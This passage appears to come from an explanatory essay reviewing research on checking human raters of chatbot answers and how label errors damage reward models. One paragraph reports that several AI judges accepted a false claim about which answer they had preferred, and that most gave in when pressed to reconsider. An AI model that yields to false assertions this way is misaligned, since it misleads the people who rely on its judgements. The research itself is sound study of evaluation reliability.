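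The engineering colleges could check the auditors because a chimney's gas has a true concentration of particulates at any moment, so two competent teams measuring it at the same time with the same equipment should get nearly the same number. But two careful raters may prefer different chatbot answers without either being wrong. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors disagreed with each other more than a quarter of the time.

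Repeating many comparisons can still expose a rater who picks at random. But if a company rewarded agreement the way the researchers rewarded accurate readings, it would also penalise honest raters with unusual tastes. The next section covers contracts that try to avoid this.

Some parts of a rating do have a true answer that doesn't depend on who is asking. An independent expert can check whether a bicycle's left pedal has a reversed thread, or whether a piece of code runs, much as the colleges checked a chimney's emissions. The buyer of ratings has an advantage over the Board here, because a stored chatbot answer stays the same, while emissions can change in the ten days between an audit and a repeat measurement.

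Raters also face a different incentive from the Gujarat auditors, who were paid by the firms they audited. A rater usually has no stake in which answer wins, so the main temptation is to save effort. The data vendor is closer to the auditors' position. It may employ both the raters and the reviewers who score them, and the AI developer that pays for the work relies partly on those scores to decide whether the work is any good. A developer could borrow the Gujarat solution by drawing a random sample of finished ratings and paying a separate firm, chosen without the vendor's involvement, to redo them.

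## Testing raters with golden questions and with each other's answers

Companies have cheaper ways to test raters than paying a second firm to redo a sample of ratings. They can mix golden questions into the work, show a rater the same pair of answers twice, or compare the rater's choices with other people's.

### Why longer tests help less than expected

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models rating as a moral hazard problem. The company checks only the answers to n golden questions and pays a fixed wage, plus a bonus if the rater passes. The rater knows these rules in advance and weighs the bonus against the effort of reading.

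In the simplest version of the model, effort θ is the probability that the rater judges a pair of answers instead of choosing at random. In another version, θ multiplies the difference between the two answers' rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. With rewards of 2 and 1, lowering θ from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of picking the better answer from 73% to 62%.

Suppose careful raters answer a golden question correctly 95% of the time. In the coin-flip version, a rater who judges half the pairs then scores 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5% on average. The chance of earning the bonus depends on the length of the test and the pass mark:

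| Pairs the rater judges | Average score | 20 questions, pass mark 17 | 100 questions, pass mark 85 | 100 questions, pass mark 92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 98% | Over 99.9% | 94% |
| Nine in ten | 90.5% | 88% | 97% | 38% |
| Half | 72.5% | 16% | 0.2% | Almost 0 |
| None | 50% | 0.1% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The 20-question test is good at catching guessers and half-careful raters. It protects less against raters who skip a tenth of the pairs, and the longer test with the same percentage pass mark protects even less. Skipping a tenth lowers the chance of a bonus by 10 percentage points in the short test but only 3 in the long one. The company can raise the pass mark to 92 out of 100, which makes raters who skip pairs much less likely to get the bonus, but then 6% of fully careful raters lose it by chance.

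Adding golden questions reduces errors less than ordinary statistics predicts, because raters can adjust their effort to the test. If a rater's effort were fixed at a level above the pass mark, the chance of a wrong verdict would fall exponentially with the number of questions. A test that was wrong 2% of the time with 20 questions would be wrong only about 0.04% of the time with 40. But a strategic rater with a comfortable margin can work a little less and still almost certainly pass. To prevent this, the company has to keep the pass mark close to the score it expects from a rater making the desired effort, so some raters who make that effort will fail.

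Most people dislike risk, so a company has to pay raters more on average to attract them if their bonus depends partly on luck. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that the company's loss from not observing effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test questions, and that in the worst case no pass/fail bonus does better. Increasing the test from 20 to 40 questions would therefore cut the loss by about 36%, and increasing it to 2,000 would divide the loss by about 16.

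*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from much the same team, compares the bonus with pay that rises in proportion to the score. With proportional pay, the loss shrinks as 1/n, so doubling the number of questions halves it, and no other contract has a faster rate. A rater also loses only a little money for one unlucky answer, instead of the whole bonus. However, Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that a pass mark gives the company clearer control over how much effort raters make.

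Both results depend on raters being able to adjust their effort by small amounts. If they could only choose between a few fixed levels, such as full care and pure guessing, the exponential rate would return, because the company would only have to tell those levels apart. The rates also don't measure how much money a real company loses, because that depends on how much its raters dislike risk and effort.

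### Golden questions that raters can't spot

The model assumes that raters work as carefully on ordinary questions as on golden ones. Suppose a batch of 400 comparisons contains 20 golden questions and a rater can recognise them. The rater judges those 20 carefully and flips a coin for the other 380. This rater passes the 20-question test 98% of the time, as often as a rater who judges all 400 carefully. The company sees a score of about 95%, even though the answers to the other 380 questions are random.

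Liu, Cai and colleagues require golden questions to have the same format as ordinary ones. They also recommend using a few dozen to a hundred of them, because raters can more easily defeat a small set. If a vendor gives everyone the same ten golden questions, for example, raters can compare notes and spot the ones that recur.

Golden questions also need answers that are nearly certain. If careful people split 60 to 40 on a question, a careful rater gives the expected answer 60% of the time and a guesser 50%. With 20 such questions and a pass mark of 12, the careful rater would pass about 60% of the time and the guesser 25%, so the company would fail many careful raters and reward many guessers.

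Liu, Cai and colleagues find suitable questions by running a reward model over the comparisons and keeping those where its predicted probability is furthest from 50%. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model matched the recorded choice in more than 90% of the comparisons in its most confident tenth. Some of the selected answers could still be wrong, and they suggest that human experts check the selection.

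Golden questions chosen from the clearest comparisons are easier than the rest of the work, so a rater who skims may get them all right and still miss a subtle error elsewhere. Raters can also do better than chance by using a shortcut, such as always picking the longer answer. If the longer answer is correct in 80% of the golden questions, a rater who does this will get at least 17 out of 20 right about 41% of the time, compared with 0.1% for someone who guesses. The company can prevent this by choosing golden questions in which the longer answer is wrong half the time. It has no similar fix for raters who ask a chatbot, since a chatbot will probably get the clearest comparisons right.

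### An experiment with attention checks

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their golden questions on 90 people from Prolific. Each person read nine pairs of chatbot answers and picked the safer one in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. The other seven also had a fairly clear correct choice, so the researchers could use them to measure the quality of each person's work.

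For 45 of the participants, the golden questions looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an *attention check* added, a sentence telling them which answer to select to get the bonus. Survey researchers often use such instructions to find people who aren't reading. The figures show how many of the seven ordinary questions participants got right:

| Type of test | Passed both test questions | Failed at least one | Difference |
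|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that golden questions separate good raters from bad ones better than attention checks do. This is plausible, because an attention check only tests whether someone noticed an instruction, whereas a golden question requires the same judgement as the job. But the evidence is weak. They report no significance test, and with seven questions per person, a difference of 11 points is less than one question. The observed advantage of 4 points for golden questions could easily be chance, since by a rough calculation its standard error is about 5 points, even if half the people in each group failed.

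One of the attention checks may also have failed careful people. To pass, participants had to follow an instruction to select an answer explaining how to humiliate a former partner online, although their main task was to choose the safer answer. Someone who read everything and stuck to the main task would have lost the bonus.

The experiment offered every participant a bonus, so it doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful. It also used only two golden questions, far fewer than the researchers recommend. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, a pure guesser would pass a two-question test 25% of the time, a half-careful rater 53% and a careful one 90%.

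### Showing a rater the same pair twice

If a company has no golden questions, it can ask an expert to judge some of the same pairs and see how often the rater agrees. This works poorly when opinions are divided. Suppose 75% of people, experts included, prefer answer A. A careful rater will then agree with the expert 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, while a rater who guesses will agree 50% of the time. Detecting such a small difference reliably takes many comparisons.

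Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many comparisons per rater an expert would have to inspect in four preference datasets. In three of them, it would take roughly 100 to 500 to bring the errors down to a reasonable level, even if the expert knew exactly what share of people preferred each answer. For a rater who makes 1,000 comparisons a week, a weekly check could mean inspecting several hundred. A company that can afford this could hire the experts to do the rating, they point out, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

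They propose *self-consistency monitoring* instead. The company repeats some pairs later in the batch and counts how often the rater makes the same choice. In their model, a guesser repeats a choice 50% of the time, while a careful rater repeats it with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for honest changes of mind. With δ = 0.02, a value they use in a simulation, a careful rater is consistent 99% of the time and a half-careful one 74.5%.

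The advantage over expert checks can be large. *Fisher information* measures how much one observation reveals about an unknown quantity, here the rater's effort θ. For these checks it equals

c² / (1 − c²θ²)

where c is how far full care raises the chance of a match above 50%, as a share of the greatest possible rise. In the example with the expert, c is 0.25, because 62.5% is a quarter of the way from 50% to 100%. For self-consistency with δ = 0.02, c is 0.98. At θ = 0.9, one repeated pair then gives about 66 times as much information as one expert check. If careful raters repeated their choices only 85% of the time, it would still give about 12 times as much.

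These figures use an assumed value for careful raters' consistency, not a measured one. Liu, Wang and colleagues find the biggest advantage on pairs where people's preferences are close to evenly split, but a careful person is also most likely to answer those pairs inconsistently. A rater may also remember the first choice or write it down.

A bigger problem is the assumption that careless raters answer at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice both times, even if the company swaps the order, and one who asks a chatbot twice will usually get the same verdict. The method therefore catches random clicking but can give a perfect score to anyone who follows a fixed rule, even a bad one.

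### Peer prediction

*Peer prediction* scores a rater by how much the rater's answers reveal about other people's answers to the same questions. Zhang, Pang and colleagues credit Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser with introducing the idea in 2005. The 2005 version required the company to know in advance how raters' judgements were related. Later versions estimate this from answers to many questions, so the company needs no correct answers.

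Paying raters simply for how often they agree with each other can reward those who don't read the messages. Suppose 5% of messages are toxic and careful raters classify messages correctly 90% of the time, making their mistakes independently. Two careful raters will agree on 82% of messages. Someone who marks everything "not toxic" without reading will agree with a careful rater on 86%, and so would earn more than a careful rater paired with another careful rater.

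A method called correlated agreement corrects this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would have on unrelated questions. For questions with two possible answers, the score is

agreement on the same question − agreement on different questions

In the example, two careful raters agree 82% of the time when they judge the same message. When the company compares their verdicts on different messages, they match about 76% of the time. Each rater's score is the difference, 6 points. The person who always marks "not toxic" agrees with a careful rater 86% of the time in both cases, and so scores zero.

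This version fails when raters use chatbots. Two raters who copy from the same chatbot agree far more on the same question than on different questions, so they score very well.

### Subtracting the chatbot's answers

To deal with this, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) have the company ask a chatbot the same questions, sort the questions by the chatbot's answer, and calculate the score separately within each group.

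Suppose the chatbot chose answer A in 100 comparisons. Two careful raters each choose A in 80 of them and B in 20, and 12 of those B choices are on the same comparisons, so the raters agree on 84 of the 100. On different comparisons they would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so each scores the difference, 16 points. A rater who copies the chatbot chooses A every time and agrees with a careful rater 80% of the time, whether on the same comparison or different ones, so the copier scores zero. Two copiers always agree in both cases and also score zero. Careful raters earn points when they disagree with the chatbot on the same comparisons as other people.

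The cancellation is exact only if the company gets the same answers as the copiers. But a chatbot may answer differently when asked again, and the raters may be using another model. Zhang, Pang and colleagues first considered a strong assumption, that once the company's chatbot answers are taken into account, the copiers' answers have almost nothing in common with each other or with the truth. Under that assumption, the method would resist nearly any form of cheating. They tested the assumption with five language models, including GPT-4, and it generally did not hold.

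When the company and the copiers used the same model, a weaker assumption held, which is that careful people share more information with each other, beyond the chatbot's answers, than copiers share with each other or with careful people. This is enough to deal with raters who judge some questions honestly and copy or guess the rest, but not with raters who form an opinion first and then combine it with the chatbot's answer. If the company doesn't know which model the copiers use, it can calculate a score for each likely model and keep the lowest.

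Zhang, Pang and colleagues tried the method on 3,459 social media comments and 10,461 preference comparisons. Nobody knew which of the original raters had cheated, so the researchers treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some gave the most common answer 90% of the time. The researchers measured success by the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen honest rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

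| Method | Preference comparisons: average AUC | Preference comparisons: AUC exceeded in 90% of trials | Toxicity of comments: average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting agreements | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Correlated agreement, grouped by chatbot answer | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

Grouping by the chatbot's answer helped a lot with preference comparisons and a little with toxicity. It helped most in the bad trials, where the other two methods scored below 0.5 and ranked cheats above honest raters. This matters because a company rarely knows what mix of cheats it has. Older statistical methods worked well when there were few copiers or the copiers used different models, because the copiers then stood out from the other raters.

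An AUC of 0.85 isn't good enough to justify dismissing people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters cheat and the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. A cutoff that flags 5% of honest raters would catch about 43 cheats but also flag 45 honest raters. A company could reasonably use the scores to decide whose work to review, as long as it had enough questions that several raters had answered. In most cases, it would also need chatbot answers to about half the questions for the scores to beat ordinary correlated agreement.

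The tests used simulated cheaters, and no real rater was paid according to this score. The models were also much weaker than today's. Zhang, Pang and colleagues warn that if chatbots become much better than people at a task, whatever people's answers still have in common, beyond what the chatbot's answers already capture, may be mostly shared mistakes. This matters less for personal preferences, because the buyer wants to know what people prefer.

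### Do these checks punish honest minorities?

Critics object that such checks reward conformity, and a simple example shows how peer prediction can do so. Suppose 80% of raters belong to a majority and 20% to a minority. Everyone is careful, members of the same group always agree, and the two groups disagree on 30% of comparisons. Each group chooses the first answer half the time, so any two raters' choices on different comparisons match 50% of the time. On the same comparison, a majority rater agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 94% of the time and a minority rater 76%. A majority rater who guessed on 41% of comparisons would also agree 76% of the time, so the company couldn't tell that rater from an honest minority rater. The minority rater could earn more by predicting the majority's choices instead of reporting an opinion.

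Zhang, Pang and colleagues prove their results for raters who are statistically alike, which excludes this case. Grouping questions by the chatbot's answer doesn't help either, because it still compares the minority rater mostly with the majority.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested the objection on real data in *Balancing Quality and Variation*. They needed datasets on subjective questions in which the original researchers had identified the spammers and kept their answers. Only two of the 22 they considered qualified. In one, 123 people, including 19 known spammers, rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 MTurk workers, including 40 spammers, answered a survey about their experiences of the work.

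The team scored every rater with three common methods and removed the lowest scorers. The first averages a rater's agreement with all the others. The second, CrowdTruth, also measures agreement but adjusts for ambiguous items. The third, MACE, estimates the probability that a rater gives the true answer instead of spamming.

On the harmful-language data, average agreement and MACE worked best when the team removed only 2% to 4% of raters, although 15% were spammers. On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer. Once the team removed more than about 5% of people, every method moved the average answer further from the genuine participants' average. The methods often kept spammers and removed people who disagreed. This fits Ghafouri and colleagues' finding that removing inconsistent raters can reverse majority verdicts.

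Most of the spammers gave answers that were statistically similar to everyone else's. Those who stood out were usually less random than honest people, because they gave nearly the same answer every time. Their behaviour doesn't fit the calculations for golden questions and repeated pairs, which model spammers as flipping coins. In a preference comparison with shuffled answers, the closest equivalent would be following a fixed rule, such as choosing the longer answer. However, Fleisig and colleagues identified spammers using the original researchers' quality checks, which may also have misclassified some people.

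The objection is weaker for golden questions about facts, such as which way to turn a bicycle pedal, and stronger for questions about safety or taste. A reward model trained mainly on the majority's choices may be very confident about a question on which a minority honestly disagrees, so the people who check the selection should come from different groups. The objection mostly doesn't apply to self-consistency monitoring, which compares raters only with themselves, so someone with unusual but stable opinions will pass.

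Companies can also compare raters with people from a similar background. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) extend MACE by estimating a separate correct answer for each group. They simulated 150 raters, 20% of them in a minority, who labelled 500 items with five ratings per item. As the groups disagreed more often, the older methods became worse at recovering the minority's view, while NUTMEG recovered most of it. Its estimates of each rater's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

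The simulation favoured NUTMEG because, as the method assumes, everyone in a group shared the same opinion and spammers answered at random. A real company would have to know which groups matter and which raters belong to them, and would still risk penalising people who disagree with their own group. It would also need more ratings, because with five randomly chosen raters per item and a minority of 20%, about a third of items would have no minority rating (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

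## Swapped preferences, inconsistent raters and damaged reward models

Many projects ask raters to explain their choices, partly so that reviewers can tell whether the raters read the answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested the reliability of such explanations by showing raters an answer they had rejected and asking why they had chosen it. Most gave a reason without objecting. Wu then flipped labels in a preference dataset to test how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate and whether the usual test would reveal them.

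### Explaining a choice they hadn't made

Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific. Each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, and explained ten of the choices. Each explanation page showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one". On four of the ten pages, this was the answer the participant had just rejected.

Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of the 200 trials. They missed the other 91% (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the trials as independent and all 18 detections came from 11 people. Psychologists call the effect *choice blindness*. In the original experiment, which used pictures of faces, people missed 87% of the swaps.

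One pair of answers dealt with the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant picked the answer about the planet Venus, then saw the other one, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it for being specific and accurate. Wu used AI models, with manual checks, to sort all 200 explanations by what they drew on:

| What the explanation drew on | Trials | Share |
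|---|---|---|
| It objected that this wasn't the chosen answer | 18 | 9.0% |
| Content of the answer the participant had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Content of the swapped-in answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

Such explanations can easily mislead a reviewer. Those in the third row are specific and fit the answer on the screen, but they can't be the reason for the choice, because the participant chose the other answer. Explanations written after an undetected swap were about as long as ordinary ones and took about as long to write. One of the vague explanations, "Good response. I like it", would fit any pair.

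But the experiment doesn't prove that the first choice was careless. Participants chose before the swap, with both answers in view, and Wu didn't measure how closely they read them. Someone can read both answers carefully, pick one, and then trust the page's record of their choice. The 69 explanations in the second row are evidence of reading, since their writers remembered content that was no longer on the screen. Nine participants who had never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, so some of them may have noticed the swaps and taken them for a glitch. The 71 vague explanations look most like signs of carelessness, but Wu sorted only the explanations from swapped trials, so we can't tell whether vague explanations were any less common in ordinary trials.

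The 91% isn't an estimate of wrong labels either, because the system stores the choice before the page changes, and professional platforms often keep both answers on the screen while the rater writes. More worryingly, participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when coin flips would give 50%. The participants or the original raters may have been careless, or the answers in each pair may have been about equally good. Showing the participants the same pairs again would help separate these explanations.

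AI judges used in place of people can also be misled about which answer they preferred. Wu had fifteen language models choose between answers, then calmly told each that it had preferred the other one. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. Some models resisted the false claim because their written reasoning was still in the conversation. Without that reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu instead stated the model's choice correctly but told it to reconsider because the other answer was much better, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. Most of these models are small or older, so current ones may do better.

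### Flipping labels on purpose

In the main experiment, Wu randomly chose 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF and swapped their preferred and rejected answers. Wu then trained reward models on the resulting datasets, using DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma, with 2 billion. Each model scored 8,552 test pairs whose labels Wu had not changed.

Wu measured pairwise accuracy and the *reward margin*, which is the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the rejected one, averaged over the test pairs. From curves fitted to the results, Wu estimates that DeBERTa's margin halves when 16.3% of labels are wrong, and Gemma's when 32.6% are wrong. DeBERTa's accuracy fell only slightly at low rates, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, it fell by 17.4 points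 to about chance.

DeBERTa trained with 10% of the labels flipped ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the version trained on the original labels. Its accuracy hardly changed because nearly as many pairs went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

The scores also came to track answer length more closely. The correlation between length and reward was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% flipped. With 50% flipped, the ordinary correlation fell back to 0.15 because all the scores had shrunk towards zero, but the rank correlation reached 0.39. Random flips can't teach a model that longer answers are better. The model seems to rely on length when the labels carry little information, presumably because of the network and the way it trains.

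Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively. Flipping the pairs with the largest margins left most of the signal intact, while flipping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it in both models. After the small-margin flips, DeBERTa ranked 40% of the test pairs differently from the clean version, compared with 23% after the large-margin flips. This matters because a tired rater is most likely to give up on close pairs, where the margin is small.

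This result may not apply to real raters, because Wu flipped every targeted close pair, whereas a rater who guesses gets about half of them right. Another reason for caution is that the result is hard to explain. Wu suggests that a reward model learns most from close pairs, and the training formula supports this when the labels are correct. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability P, training pushes the two rewards apart with a strength of 1 − P, which is 0.45 when P is 55% and 0.05 when P is 95%. But flipping the label changes 0.45 to −0.55 and 0.05 to −0.95, a change of exactly 1 in both cases. The formula alone therefore doesn't explain why flips on close pairs would do more harm, and the finding needs repeating on other data.

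HH-RLHF already contained labeling errors. The company's researchers agreed with its raters only about 63% of the time, which Wu takes to imply that 10% to 15% of labels were wrong. But if researchers and raters made independent errors at the same rate, 63% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 25% of the time (0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63). Some of the disagreement is surely a matter of taste, so the number of existing errors is unknown. The point at which the margin halves counts only the errors added to them.

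### Why accuracy hides the damage

Suppose 80% of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in rewards that fits this best is the natural logarithm of 0.80/0.20, or 1.39. Now flip 16% of the labels at random. A wins if a rater preferred it and the label survived, or if a rater preferred B and the label flipped:

0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.16 = 0.704

The observed preference is 70.4%, and the best-fitting margin falls to ln(0.704/0.296), or 0.87. More than a third of the margin has gone, but A still has the higher reward, so the pair still counts as correct. The same calculation for other error rates can be set beside DeBERTa's measured accuracy:

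| Labels flipped | Observed preference for A | Best-fitting margin | DeBERTa's loss of accuracy on all test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 | – |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 0.9 points |
| 16% | 70.4% | 0.87 | Not tested |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

Randomly flipping fewer than half the labels never reverses a majority if there are enough labels. For an 80–20 pair, the calculated halving point is about 22% of labels flipped, which is between Wu's estimates for the two models. DeBERTa's accuracy fell slightly because its training data was limited, and noise obscures a weaker signal more easily.

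A company's own test would probably reveal less than Wu's, because the test comparisons usually come from the same raters as the training data. If every pair were an 80–20 pair, a reward model that always ranked the better answer first would match 80% of clean test labels and 70.4% of labels with 16% flipped. The company would see only the 70.4%, which would look normal next to the 72.4% of OpenAI's InstructGPT reward model.

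Wu found statistical tests that detect when as few as 10% of labels are flipped, but they require several trained models or a reference model known to be clean. Large errors can therefore go unnoticed for a long time. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, had a scoring bug, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. According to Wu, people found the bug by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

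### Does a smaller margin matter?

Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, so a developer could easily repair the damage by halving the penalty too. A developer who didn't notice would get slower progress. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives a chatbot's answers very similar scores, and that a more accurate reward model therefore isn't necessarily a better teacher.

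Flipped labels shrink large margins proportionally more than small ones. With 16% of labels flipped, the margin of a 55–45 pair falls from 0.20 to 0.14, a loss of about a third, and the margin of a 95–5 pair falls from 2.94 to 1.42, a loss of just over half. The reward model then penalises terrible answers too little relative to slightly inferior ones, and no single change to the penalty corrects this.

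Wu tested the practical effect with *best-of-N* selection, in which a chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 answers and had each damaged reward model choose among 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the chosen answers. When that model also chose the answers, the gain over a single random answer was 0.335 on its scale. The gain shrank as the share of flipped labels grew, and was effectively zero when 50% were flipped.

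Even the useless model gave its chosen answers higher scores as N increased, because the highest of 64 random numbers is on average larger than the highest of two. A developer watching only the reward model's score would therefore see it rise steadily whether or not the answers improved.

The test can't show how much worse the answers would seem to people, because the judge was the clean reward model. That model was also one of those being compared, and it has its own biases, including a mild one toward longer answers. Best-of-N depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, so any loss has to come from changed rankings, not from smaller margins alone. Best-of-N also leaves the chatbot unchanged, and Wu didn't train a chatbot on the damaged rewards.

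### When errors average out

Random errors arguably matter little to a developer with plenty of data, who can compensate by buying more comparisons. For close pairs, flipping a share s of the labels reduces the information in the dataset by a factor of about (1 − 2s)². With 16% flipped, the 160,800 comparisons would hold as much information as roughly 74,000 clean ones, and with 30% flipped, about 26,000.

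Losing half the data may do little harm. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied how the improvement from a reward model depends on the number of comparisons used to train it. The researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained much smaller ones on up to 300,000 of its choices. The best achievable improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of this rule, going from 300,000 comparisons to 150,000 would reduce the improvement by only about 3%.

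In some runs, Aouad and colleagues made the simulated raters fallible, so that 33.6% of the labels differed from the error-free ones. The gain followed the same curve, though less closely, and they suspect that more comparisons are needed to average out the noise. The raters' errors followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so they fell mostly on close pairs, much as a tired rater's would. Under this formula, raters mislabel a near-tie at most about half the time, whereas Wu's selective test made every close label wrong. Raters who guess on hard pairs are therefore probably less harmful than Wu's test suggests.

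*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found that reward models were robust to corrupted labels. With 25% of the labels corrupted at random, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, was 80.4%, compared with 84.3% without corruption. Corrupting all of them gave 53.2%, close to chance, so corrupting a label seems to have meant replacing it with a random one rather than reversing it. If so, about half of the corrupted labels would still be correct. These results also measure accuracy, which doesn't show whether the margin is shrinking.

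### When they don't

Averaging works only if errors point in different directions. Suppose again that 80% of careful raters prefer the better answer of each pair, and that the better answer is the longer one half the time. Now let 32% of the labels come from careless raters. If they guess, 16% of all labels are flipped, as in the earlier example. If they always choose the longer answer, the result is very different:

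| Source of careless labels | Preference for the better answer when it is shorter | When it is longer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 32% from raters who guess | 70.4% | 70.4% | 70.4% |
| 32% from raters who choose the longer answer | 54.4% | 86.4% | 70.4% |
| 40% from raters who guess | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| 40% from raters who choose the longer answer | 48% | 88% | 68% |

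Both kinds of careless rater give wrong labels equally often on average, so an audit that only counted wrong labels would treat them as equally bad. But more data from guessers still brings the reward model closer to the right ranking, while more data from raters who choose by length only reinforces the value it assigns to length. Once raters who choose by length supply more than 37.5% of the labels, the longer answer wins even in pairs where four out of five careful raters prefer the shorter one.

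The worse reward model can then have the higher pairwise accuracy. In the last row, a reward model that always prefers the longer answer would match 52% of the recorded choices in the half of the pairs where the shorter answer is better and 88% in the other half, or 70% overall. A reward model trained on data in which 40% of the raters guess would rank every pair correctly but match only 68% of its raters' choices. A company that compared the two scores would pick the first model, which ranks half of the pairs incorrectly.

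Real errors probably lie between these extremes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that errors in preference data are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts. Errors also distort some people's views more than others'. In simulations by Ivey and colleagues, raising the share of careless labels from none to 25% reduced the accuracy of the recovered minority opinions by about 4% on average, because a small group has fewer labels to average out the errors.

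### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that much of the inconsistency in human feedback is systematic. They measured inconsistency in two ways. The simpler was to check whether a rater gave nearly identical items scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot conversations, raters did this in 136 of 683 pairs of ratings of nearly identical items, or 20%.

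They looked closely at 44 of these cases, in which the same person had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. One rater gave a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of any real preference that the scores might express. They attributed 14 to opinions formed on the spot, such as whether a neutral answer about the rapper Kanye West was balanced or evasive. In four cases the rater had apparently misread the task or not read the answer. These labels are interpretations, since a person who clicks without reading could also give a greeting 10 one day and 100 the next.

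The finding about harm uses the other measure and a different dataset. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people from Prolific each rate how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the same person's ratings

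A ratio of 1 means someone's ratings of privacy requests are no more alike than ratings picked at random from everything they rated. A ratio well below 1 is supposed to indicate a stable attitude. The analysis covers only themes in which the person had rated at least five requests.

Ghafouri and colleagues call the people with below-average ratios more consistent. These people rated requests as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. To see whether this would affect a dataset, the researchers simulated small panels. They repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took the majority verdict, counting a rating above 50 as harmful. They did this separately for all raters, the more consistent half and the less consistent half. In this simulation, removing inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts.

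The 18.7% figure may combine two comparisons. The paper's appendix counts 17 flipped requests out of 150 (11.3%) when only the more consistent half remains, and another 11 when only the less consistent half remains. The two counts together give 18.7%. The 13.2 points are also the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would raise the overall average by about half that.

PluriHarms also contains an unusual number of borderline cases. Li and colleagues chose 64% of the requests from the middle of the range of harm, where a small change in the average rating can move a request across the line. Ordinary data would probably show fewer flips. Any change in the pool of raters will also flip some close verdicts, and the simulation didn't test a randomly chosen half of the pool to measure how many.

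### Who gets filtered out

A more basic weakness of the inconsistency ratio is that requests on the same theme can deserve different ratings. For example, a careful rater might score five privacy requests, ranging from harmless to dangerous, at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, while someone who reacts only to the topic gives them all about 80. If the two raters' scores vary equally overall, the careful rater gets the higher ratio and looks less consistent.

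This could also help to explain why consistent raters were stricter. People who rate nearly everything on a theme close to 100 have little room to vary, so strictness alone can lower their inconsistency ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues found a correlation of −0.65 between a person's inconsistency ratio and average harm rating, and they conclude that the noise is biased towards leniency. That may be true, but part of the correlation could come from the scale's upper limit.

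The simpler measure is less open to this objection but has a similar problem when the items aren't identical. Ghafouri and colleagues treated two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems as equivalent, and one rater scored them 100 and 0. But the average ratings for the two requests also differed by 15 points, so raters in general seem to have seen a difference in the wording that the researchers considered unimportant.

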